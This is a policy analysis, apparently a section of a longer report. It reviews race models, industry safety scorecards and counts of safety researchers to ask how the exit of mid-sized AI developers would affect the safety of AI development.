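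A little evidence suggests that laggards take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 172 pairs of people played a game in which a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate payoff but increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. Players who had fallen behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, and players copied opponents who had just chosen it.

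The effect of position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and the researchers looked for it only after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. The copying effect was more robust. If companies behave like these players, a struggling mid-sized developer might cut corners and prompt others to follow, so its exit could improve safety. But people playing in pairs for small stakes are a poor model for companies with boards, investors and lawyers.

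### Races that unfold over time

Later models let developers choose how fast to go, and in most of them more competitors mean more danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models N identical labs that share the risk of a catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. Delay reduces the risk because it gives safety research time to catch up. If a common rule bound all the labs, one more month of delay would be worthwhile when it cut the cumulative hazard by at least r, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab waits the extra month only if doing so cuts the hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. The first term is N times r because each lab ignores the damage its speed does to the others' prospects. In the second term, κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain.

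With three labs and Gan's chosen values, the threshold is 0.25% a month under a common rule and 8.3% in a race. Two racing labs put 11% of their compute into making models more capable and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. With three labs, these figures are 50% and 75%, and with four they are 95% and 81%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three labs would race at the assumed speed, so these percentages are not forecasts. Gan also assumed that adding a lab does not by itself add danger if all labs keep to the same speed. If each lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rose in every case from one lab to five.

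In Gan's contest, unlike in the race model, a developer somewhat behind the leaders still has a substantial chance of winning. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by only 2.5, so a lab that arrives three months after two level leaders still has about a 29% chance. The best open-weight models lag by about three months. If the formula is roughly right, then, the strongest mid-sized developers put competitive pressure on the largest ones, and the exit of those mid-sized developers would reduce it.

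Publishing research could relieve more of the competitive pressure. If every lab shared its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set. But real open-weight developers publish after a delay, keep some research private and cannot make the largest developers publish theirs.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competing firms that share a fixed pool of resources. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. According to a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can pursue both speed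 and safety. This supports the view that a few rich labs are safer than many poor ones, provided that the resources of firms that leave stay in the industry and the remaining firms are not so eager to win that they spend everything on speed.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how two firms might restrain themselves without a regulator. Each can speed up or pause at any time while a safety threshold rises steadily, and disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm passes it. Both firms race if the hazard is low, only restraint is stable if it is high, and either can happen in between. In the restrained outcome, a firm that is behind always races to catch up, while the leader goes a chosen distance past the threshold and then waits until the threshold or its rival catches up.

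Hiding progress makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowledge increases danger. This is because their teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's moves. Real labs release AI models repeatedly, which makes Fudenberg and Koh's assumption more realistic. Under that assumption, mid-sized developers also have some value if they are skilled enough to tell how far the largest developers have progressed.

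### When customers pay for safety

Competition can also encourage safety if unsafe products cost their sellers money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies a language model to m competing businesses. The businesses might be travel agencies whose chatbots give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The agencies, not the provider, pay for such accidents.

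The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each business then negotiates a fee, decides how much training to add and chooses how much to sell. If n is the provider's training data and k is the business's own, the business's cost per unit of sales is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with perfect training and b is the size of the safety penalty. The exponent β sets how quickly training reduces the penalty, and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, reflects the fact that the provider's general data suits each business less well than its own. If λ now stands for the cost of one item of training data, the business aims for a total of

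k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

and collects whatever the provider has not already supplied: k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ). A measures how much profit the business loses when its costs rise.

A safer chatbot lowers a business's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals. The business counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry they are only a transfer. Businesses therefore do more safety training than would maximise their joint profit. With m businesses, A is (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times the value that would maximise joint profit, where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With γ = 0.5 and β = 1, two businesses aim for 15% more safety training than the joint optimum, and ten aim for twice the optimum.

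Competition also cuts profits. In the same example, each business's own target falls by about a third when the number of businesses rises from two to ten, and the ratio goes up only because the joint optimum falls faster. With enough businesses, the provider's training takes over and the total rises again, because one round of its training serves them all.

The provider may still do too little training, because it pays the whole cost and recovers only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose businesses pay a flat subscription and bargaining gives the provider half the gain. If ρ = 0.5 and the businesses still do some training of their own, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise joint profit.

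Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as toxic language and bad advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that the businesses are alike, that access to AI does not let one of them drive out the others, and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. The joint-profit benchmark ignores harm to bystanders, so exceeding it does not prove a product is safe enough.

Tsoy discusses markets with several providers only in an appendix. A second provider gives each business a better alternative, which lowers fees but leaves safety training unchanged, as long as switching is costly. Losing a mid-sized provider would therefore raise customers' fees without making models less safe. But providers in this extension do not compete on safety, so we can't infer from it whether such competition would make models safer. Open-weight models also mainly hold down fees by giving businesses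 an alternative. A business that adopted one would end up with the same total safety training or less, because Tsoy assumes that the developers of open models provide only a basic level. That assumption would be false for a mid-sized developer that gave its open models more safety training.

### Fixed costs and an evaluator's income

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that ordinary models of research and development treat safety testing as a fixed cost or a temporary delay. The models above largely omit fixed costs, even though these are the main reason to expect developers of different sizes to behave differently. In Gan's model, labs set aside a share of their compute for safety, and in Tsoy's, costs rise in proportion to the amount of training data.

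Suppose, as an invented example, that a thorough dangerous-capability evaluation costs every developer $5 million. That is 0.05% of revenue for a giant with $10 billion in revenue, 5% for a mid-sized firm with $100 million, and 25 times the whole budget of a $200,000 open-weight project. If both companies would otherwise make a 10% profit, the evaluation takes 0.5% of the giant's profit and half of the mid-sized firm's. The mid-sized firm will be tempted to skip it or do a cheaper version.

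The figure for the open-weight project overstates the burden of testing, since such projects often modify another developer's model. If the original developer tests the model once and a thousand projects build on it, the cost is $5,000 per project. Each project would still have to check that its own changes had not made the model dangerous. A mid-sized developer that publishes tested weights can therefore provide small projects with testing they could not afford themselves.

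In another invented example, a third-party evaluator needs $20 million a year. Four giants pay $3 million each and eight mid-sized firms pay $1 million each. If the eight disappear and the evaluator's costs stay the same, each giant must pay $5 million. An evaluator that offends one giant then risks losing 25% of its income, up from 15%.

The higher price depends on the evaluator's costs staying the same. If serving the eight had cost $8 million, the evaluator could shrink and keep charging each giant $3 million. Each giant would still provide 25% of its income, because it would have four equal clients. Grants or government money would reduce that dependence. So the threat to the evaluator's independence, unlike the threat to its budget, doesn't depend on its costs staying the same, but it applies only to evaluators that rely on developers' fees.

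### What a model with three tiers would need

No published model appears to include giants, mid-sized developers and small open-weight projects together, and nobody has derived the effect of a missing middle tier on safety, in either direction. The labs in Gan's model are identical. *Racing to the Precipice* has teams of different ability, but they all face the same costs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has only two players, a frontrunner and a laggard.

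A model with three tiers would need an assumption about what mid-sized developers compete on. In both Gan's model and Tsoy's, developers want to take business from rivals. This makes Gan's labs reckless, because arriving early wins the prize, but it makes Tsoy's businesses careful, because having fewer costly accidents wins customers. Mid-sized developers that sell to banks and governments may be closer to Tsoy's businesses, at least for errors their customers can see. Customers are much less likely to notice, or pay to prevent, a small chance that an AI model will help somebody make a weapon.

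A formal model of the missing middle tier would also have to let trailing developers cause harm. In the race model only the winner can cause a disaster, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model only the leader's capability matters. But a criminal can misuse an AI system that is six months behind the frontier. The exit of mid-sized developers removes a source of such misuse if they are careless with the weights they publish, but adds one if they are careful and their users move to less careful suppliers.

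Finally, the model would need to include any checking that mid-sized developers do on the giants. Suppose, using invented figures, that without such checks the giants' models have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and that the middle tier's exit would ease the race enough to cut this to 9%. The exit then lowers the overall risk only if the mid-sized firms had been catching fewer than one dangerous flaw in ten before it did harm. If they had been catching one in five, for example, the risk with them in place was 8%, and losing them raises it to 9%.

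## Scorecards: how safety practices spread among developers

Most of the formal models treat a developer's level of care as its own decision, but developers also copy one another. When one publishes a safety framework, others may follow even if no law requires it. The argument about norm diffusion depends on mid-sized companies passing such practices down from the largest ones. Several groups of researchers now score developers on their safety practices. These scores show whether mid-sized companies adopt the practices at all, though they can't prove who copied whom.

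### Why organisations copy one another

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations in the same field grow alike even when the changes don't make them more efficient. One reason is pressure from the state, or from customers and suppliers that an organisation depends on. Another is that managers who are unsure what works copy an organisation that looks successful. Professional ties also spread ideas of good practice, because people train together, belong to the same associations and move between employers.

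Imitation of this kind counts against the claim that mid-sized developers act as go-betweens. It implies that managers who don't know how to handle severe risks will copy Anthropic or OpenAI, not another company of 200 people. If volunteer projects do the same, they don't need a mid-sized company to pass safety practices down to them. Professional ties would help a mid-sized developer that hires from the largest ones, but the deals with Inflection, Adept and Character.AI moved staff from smaller developers to larger companies.

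Governments mostly put pressure on the top tier. For example, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a White House task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Mid-sized developers answer more to their customers, so one that sells to banks will probably behave differently from one that sells to hobbyists.

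Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman made a more hopeful prediction for the middle tier in *Middle-Status Conformity* (2001). They argued that actors in the middle of a status order conform the most, because those at the top are secure enough to break the rules and those at the bottom have little standing to lose. They found that middle-status law firms in Silicon Valley were less likely than firms at the top or bottom to take up family law, which corporate lawyers looked down on. Similarly, middle-status stock analysts were the least willing to advise clients to sell.

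If AI developers behave this way, mid-sized companies will follow safety norms most faithfully, and the industry would lose its best conformers if they disappeared. But the theory is about status rather than size, and it applies only when middle-status companies want an audience's approval. That audience may not care about safety. For example, a developer whose customers expect cheap models with published weights can conform by releasing them early.

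### The White House commitments

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024, including testing for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting a model's limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the companies had kept them. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

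The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of the most advanced AI, averaged 74.4%. Each of them scored higher than all ten other companies, which averaged 40.7%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%.

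These two gaps compare almost the same groups of companies. All six Forum members signed in July 2023, and the only other company to sign then was Inflection, which scored 36.7%. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff nine months before evidence collection ended. Without Inflection, the early signatories' average is identical to the Forum's, so the date of signing adds no independent evidence.

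The ten low scorers include large companies such as Apple, IBM (53.3%) and Nvidia (50.0%). Apple, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce average about 42%, while Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI, three start-ups outside the Forum that had trained their own models, average about 39%. Size therefore made very little difference outside the Forum. Inflection and Google were the only companies to earn the point for giving their trust-and-safety teams real authority.

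Some companies scored low because the commitments didn't suit them. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House asked for stronger security around model weights from companies that largely don't develop models. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, including Meta, Cohere and Nvidia. Poor fit raised other scores, because many companies that make no audio or images automatically got the four points for watermarking, as many as Apple earned in total.

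### Who kept the Seoul promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks which of them have done so. In December 2025 its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included 12 companies with a framework and six without one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

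Size does seem to affect whether signatories published a framework for severe risks. Eight of the ten very large or very well-funded companies had published one. Among the seven smaller start-ups, only Cohere and Magic, which builds coding models, had done so. Excluding Inflection, which had already lost most of its staff, that is still only two of six.

A developer's country also matters. None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) had published a framework. The Chinese state regulates AI directly, so Chinese companies may see less point in writing public rules for themselves. That explanation does not apply to Mistral, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that both Mistral and Zhipu still had no framework by June 2026.

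The published frameworks differ considerably. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checked all 12 for nine elements, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. Six frameworks contain all nine: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon's has eight, Magic's has seven, xAI's has six, and those of Nvidia and Naver, a South Korean internet company, have five each.

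Cohere's framework has only four of the nine elements. It has no capability thresholds, and it doesn't list conditions under which the company would stop developing or releasing a model. It covers risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure computer code, but not biological weapons. Those may well be the risks Cohere's business customers worry about. A small budget doesn't explain the omissions very well, since Nvidia could afford a complete framework and still left out four elements. Magic's framework is fuller, but part of it was a promise to develop detailed tests before releasing frontier coding models.

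METR has also written a sample policy for weaker developers, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. A developer that adopted it would begin with cheap preliminary tests, using one threshold for general capability and others that a model would cross before it became hazardous. Separate measures, with thresholds for specific hazardous capabilities, apply at the frontier. A mid-sized company could therefore put off the most expensive tests until it had reason to think its model might be dangerous. METR describes the draft as illustrative and doesn't recommend particular details.

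A non-profit has thus done the adapting that mid-sized developers are supposed to do under the argument about norm diffusion, and any small project can use the result without waiting for Cohere or Mistral to go first. But a free template does not guarantee adoption. Mistral and Zhipu could have used this one but published nothing, which suggests that unwillingness held them back more than inability.

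### Safety grades and transparency scores

The *AI Safety Index* covers nine developers and 37 indicators in six areas. For the summer 2026 edition, staff of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). They judged companies against an absolute standard, regardless of company size, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the area grades.

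Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). Zhipu (0.88) and Alibaba (0.87) were well behind, and xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. Grades did not simply follow size, and mid-sized developers did not conform most. xAI, which has funding comparable to the largest developers, did worse than Zhipu, and Mistral, the clearest example of a mid-sized Western developer on the list, came last.

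Mistral objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the method penalises open-weight developers. It said its customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The objection has some merit, because one indicator assesses whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, and no company can prevent this once the weights are public. But Alibaba and Zhipu also publish weights, and both received a C− for current harms, while Mistral received an F. Mistral could also have answered the survey and written the framework it promised in Seoul without giving up open weights.

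Axios also notes that the panel includes several prominent researchers who are very worried about advanced AI. Their views probably affect the harshness of the grades more than the ranking of the companies. The choice of companies is a more serious problem for judging the middle tier, because the institute picks developers mainly for having highly capable models and so leaves out Cohere, AI21, MiniMax and Moonshot.

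Mid-sized companies look much better in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, from training data to how often they enforce their usage rules. IBM scored 95, followed by two mid-sized developers, the American start-up Writer with 72 and AI21 with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35. Mistral was near the bottom with 18, just above xAI and the image company Midjourney, with 14 each.

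Wan and colleagues suggest that customers explain much of this. A business that builds a product on another developer's model takes on some of its risks, so it wants to know about training data and test results. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 and Amazon) averaged 68, compared with about 29 for the other nine. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's point about the pressure a company faces from organisations it depends on.

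Most of the indicators have little to do with severe risks, but AI21 did well on the ones that do. It was one of four companies, with Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, to evaluate a model's risks before release and publish the results at the time. AI21, Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 60% on the five risk indicators, compared with 40% for Writer, 20% for Google and zero for Mistral. The industry therefore lost one of its more open developers when AI21 retreated from selling models.

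However, AI21 and Writer are not a fair sample of the middle tier. Wan and colleagues approached 23 companies. Zhipu and Stability AI didn't reply, and 01.AI and Cohere declined, as did Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One company said its team was too busy to prepare a report. Filling in 100 answers takes roughly as much work at a company of 200 people as at Google, so it takes up a larger share of the smaller company's staff time.

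Companies gained a lot by writing their own reports. Those that did averaged about 54 points, compared with about 25 for those that left the job to the researchers. Part of that gap reflects openness in general, since the companies that wrote reports also did somewhat better on indicators that anyone could check. But AI21 rose from 47 to 66 just by responding to the first draft of its scores. Anthropic's final score was about 47.

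AI21 and Writer also had less to keep secret. Writer spent $7 million to $8 million building its model, a tiny fraction of what a leading model costs. The companies thought to have used the most computing power disclosed the least about it.

The index offers a rough test of whether developers copy others of their own size. Wan and colleagues counted how often each pair of companies received the same result on an indicator. AI21 matched Mistral on 52 of the 100 indicators and Writer on 60, but it matched Google on 69 and OpenAI on 65. Anthropic and OpenAI matched on 85, and Anthropic disclosed all but two of the items that OpenAI disclosed. These two large companies therefore resembled each other much more closely than the mid-sized companies did.

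This measure is crude. Two companies that disclose almost nothing will match on most indicators, which is why Mistral appears similar to xAI and Midjourney. Anthropic and OpenAI may also be alike because former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, rather than because either studied the other's disclosures. Even so, companies in a middle tier that passed on a shared set of practices would presumably follow those practices themselves, and these three companies had little in common.

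### Size, country, customers or the Forum

The table compares average scores by kind of company. Each cell lists the scores in the order the kinds are named. "Smaller" means Cohere, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI on the White House commitments; Zhipu, DeepSeek and Mistral in the safety index; and AI21, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and Writer in the transparency index.

| Comparison | White House commitments (%) | AI Safety Index (0–4.3) | Transparency Index (0–100) |
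|---|---|---|---|
| Forum members / others | 74 / 41 | 2.07 / 0.64 | 38 / 42 |
| Larger / smaller companies | 58 / 38 | 1.63 / 0.56 | 41 / 40 |
| American / other | 55 / 40 | 1.78 / 0.64 | 43 / 36 |
| Mainly sell to businesses / others | – | – | 68 / 29 |

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum is the best predictor of scores on the two safety scorecards. On both, every member scored higher than every non-member. Much of the apparent effect of country and size reflects Forum membership, because all the members are large American companies. Among non-members, the only American company in the safety index is xAI, which scored 0.65, slightly below the Chinese average of 0.74. Larger non-members scored a little higher than smaller ones (0.76 against 0.56), but that comparison includes only five companies.

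The type of customer best explains the transparency scores, and neither size nor Forum membership helps explain them. IBM accounts for nearly all of the American advantage. Without it, American companies average 36.5 and the others 35.5. Amazon is an exception to the customer pattern, because it sells to businesses but scored only 39. The type of customer also doesn't explain why Cohere, which sells to businesses too, has a thin framework and a middling score on the White House commitments. Business customers may ask more about copyright and reliability than about weapons.

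None of this shows that joining the Forum made any company safer. The Forum's technical reports are meant partly to help companies keep their voluntary commitments, but companies that already take severe risks seriously, or can pay for a large policy department, are also more likely to join. Comparing companies before and after they joined would help, and a little evidence of this kind exists for transparency. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the month of the previous transparency index. By the 2025 index, Amazon's score had fallen by 2 points and Meta's by 29. The 2025 indicators were stricter, so some decline was likely, but there is no sign that membership made either company more open.

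If the Forum does spread good practice, it does so among very large developers. None of its six members is mid-sized, so mid-sized developers would have to learn the same practices from published documents or from the people they hire. They can't pass on much that they haven't adopted themselves. None of these scorecards covers the last step of the argument, the spread of practices from mid-sized companies to small open-weight projects. Wan and colleagues exclude non-profit and academic developers, Wang and colleagues cover only companies that signed the commitments, and the Future of Life Institute covers only leading companies.

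### What published documents leave out

Scores based on public documents can be too low for a developer that tests carefully but says nothing about it, and too high for one that publishes an excellent policy and ignores it. Wang and colleagues accept that some companies may have kept commitments without leaving public evidence. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently check what companies tell it. Mid-sized developers with few policy staff probably lose more by not publishing than the largest developers do, though nobody has measured how much.

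Tests of the models themselves avoid this problem. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held. An attacker could get past those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, even though Google DeepMind's grade in the *AI Safety Index* is about three times xAI's.

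All four developers in that test were very large companies. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use. Smaller developers can copy it directly, as they can METR's template, without a mid-sized company as an intermediary.

There is less direct evidence on other developers, and it isn't encouraging. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Younger and smaller companies make most of the best open-weight models, so these companies' low grades probably reflect how their models behave as well as missing paperwork.

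Published policies also don't show the safety practices a developer passes on through its weights. If a company left material about cyberattacks out of a model's training, every small project that built on the model would start from the safer version, whether or not its members cared about safety. Users can strip out a model's refusals, but teaching it skills it never learned should take more work. A mid-sized developer could therefore spread a safety practice without anyone copying its policies, and none of these three scorecards would show it.

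### When the giants weaken their own promises

Everything so far assumes that the giants' practices are worth copying. In December 2025, METR found that eight of the 12 frameworks contained conditions for halting development, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The *AI Safety Index* reports that all four have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold.

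Anthropic's change drew the most criticism. METR's *Published company policies* dates version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework to February 2026. The company had previously committed to pause by itself if necessary, but it now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. One reviewer for the index thought the change had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". OpenAI's framework also leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. A reviewer described all the developers' position as "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

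These changes can reasonably be defended, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, and a promise that nobody expects a company to keep isn't worth much. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that they support having the option to slow down or pause if other well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, do the same under terms that everyone can verify. But they have not defined what would trigger such a pause or who would decide, so for now each company can wait for the others.

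If a giant's promise of restraint depends on what its competitors do, a capable company with no framework, such as Mistral or Zhipu, gives the giant a reason to relax. Mid-sized developers can then influence the giants as well as be influenced by them, and the exit of a careless one could make the giants' promises slightly firmer. The effect is probably small, because the giants mostly watch one another.

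Weaker norms can spread as easily as strong ones. Between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually dropped their bans on military uses of their models, and all four now seek defence work, as do xAI and Mistral. Anthropic kept first place in the index after weakening its commitment to pause, which is roughly what Phillips and Zuckerman would expect of a company at the top. A mid-sized developer writing its first framework in 2027 will probably start from the giants' current versions, including their conditional pledges. Magic and G42 wrote their frameworks earlier, and in December 2025 both still listed conditions for halting development.

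## Counts of safety researchers and their papers

Developers need staff to run the tests they commit to in their safety frameworks. Public counts of safety researchers include nobody from a mid-sized developer. This may mean that such companies do little safety research, but the counts are rough and also omit some very large companies.

### Where the researchers work

The most detailed headcount is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on a forum for people in the field. Its author used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations that work on AI safety, then used each one's team page, LinkedIn and published work to guess how many full-time technical researchers it had. The total came to 604 people at 67 active organisations. (Another version gives 620 at 68 because it lists one group twice.) A separate list adds about 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy.

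The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had the largest technical team, with 50 people. METR had 31. The median organisation had five researchers, and 43 organisations had fewer than ten. The table groups the entries by kind of employer.

| Employer | Researchers, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Giant labs (Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5) | 90 | 15% |
| Mid-sized developers | 0 | 0% |
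| Small open-weight projects (EleutherAI) | 5 | 1% |
| University groups | about 130 | 22% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 8% |
| Others, mostly non-profits and start-ups | about 330 | 54% |

The figures for the giant labs are probably much too low. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and another was surprised that it and Anthropic had so few safety researchers. The author replied that the count covers only teams working full time on safety research, so it could miss many people who do some safety work. A third reader noticed that the author had raised the estimates for past years, partly because of a change of method, and suggested that the real total for 2025 might be 50% to 100% higher than the estimate, or between 900 and 1,200.

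Nobody seems to have repeated the count in 2026. The closest equivalent is Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), which covers only the leading laboratories. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarises the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Mentat adds that xAI's team reportedly had two or three people and OpenAI's about 200, whereas the forum post gave OpenAI 15. Mentat also notes that the column doesn't define "safety". If Olson included policy staff or content moderators, that could explain much of the difference.

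A company can be missing from the forum post's list and still have safety researchers. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are missing, and all three publish safety research. AI21 is also missing, but somebody there must have carried out the risk tests it published. The post's author was looking for organisations known for safety work and could easily have overlooked a few testers inside a product team.

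No mid-sized developer appears on the list, which is still weak evidence that their safety teams are small. The list includes organisations with only one researcher. If a developer with 250 employees had the same share of safety staff as the giants, 3.4%, it would have eight or nine, more than most of the organisations on the list.

### Papers at the main conferences

Counting papers captures more of the field than counting staff, because it includes researchers who don't work for a safety organisation. In 2026 a small team used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety papers. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, with one conference still to come).

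The team then searched the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found links in about 600 papers. MATS, a non-profit that trains new researchers, led the most papers, with 48. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, led 46 and Google DeepMind led 42. The method favoured MATS and Mila. MATS could be credited for a paper that mentioned it only in the acknowledgments, while a company was credited with leading a paper only if its staff were the lead authors. The big companies are ahead when every paper with at least one author from the organisation is counted, with 107 for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Google DeepMind's staff therefore contributed to about 65 papers that others led.

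Most of the growth has come from outside the dedicated safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on the team's list. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the team could retrieve had such a link. The search missed perhaps one affiliation in ten, but even allowing for that, hundreds of the 2026 papers had no link. The forum post's count of 604 researchers must therefore leave out a large part of the field.

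No mid-sized developer is among the leaders in the conference data, but the search wasn't designed to find one. A paper written entirely at Cohere, for example, would probably be among the 1,700 or so with no link to a listed organisation. The team published its data with a link to every paper, so someone could check the authors' employers to find out how much mid-sized developers publish.

ETO, a research group that tracks scientific publications, ranks companies by their number of safety articles. Its top ten for 2019 to 2024 are all very large companies, including Microsoft with 326 articles, the German engineering group Bosch with 93 and the Chinese search company Baidu with 76. A developer needed about one article a month to make the list. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears on it, probably because they publish much of their research on their own websites, which academic databases tend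 to miss. ETO also defines safety very broadly. It explains in *Still a drop in the bucket* that it tried to include everything in the general area, using a machine-learning model that sometimes picks out the wrong articles. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of whether a company with 200 staff does any safety research.

Reputation is also an unreliable guide. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) describes how people in the field generally rank companies by how much they put into safety. Anthropic comes first, followed by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines. Mristral ranks below them, level with Meta and xAI, and Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba come last. The author then measured safety's share of publications at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and found that OpenAI did much better than its reputation. Mistral's reputation could be wrong as well.

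### What companies and universities study

A field with few employers may also study a narrow range of problems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares 383 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from five large companies with 795 from six American universities, all dated between January 2020 and March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this research than any of the universities.

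The companies' most influential work was on alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developer intends, and on testing, most of it before release. Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. Neither group wrote much about problems that arise once people use a model. Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for eight such subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and attempts to influence users, and found them in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. After dividing the credit for joint papers, they counted eight company papers and 53 university papers on misinformation. No paper in either group covered users who become addicted to a chatbot or form a relationship with one.

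Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise harm from its own product, and a philosophy that treats the model itself as the main source of danger and concentrates on catastrophes. A reader who thinks catastrophe is the main danger would agree with the companies' emphasis on alignment. The point about data is harder to dispute. Companies hold the records of how people use their models and where the models fail, while outside researchers mostly have to rely on press reports and a few released chat logs.

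All five companies in the comparison were very large, so it provides no direct evidence about mid-sized developers. A mid-sized developer that sells to hospitals or banks would have the records needed to study medical or financial errors, and its customers might insist that it do so. More such developers might therefore broaden what the field studies, but nobody appears to have shown that they publish more on these subjects than the largest companies do.

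### What mid-sized employers could add

A developer has to reach a certain size before it can do its own safety research. If the smallest team that works well has five people, the median in the forum post, a developer that gives 3.4% of its jobs to safety needs about 150 employees. AI21 was big enough at its peak but no longer is. A developer with 50 employees would have to put a tenth of them on safety. This minimum is rough because some researchers work productively alone and a company can choose to spend more on safety.

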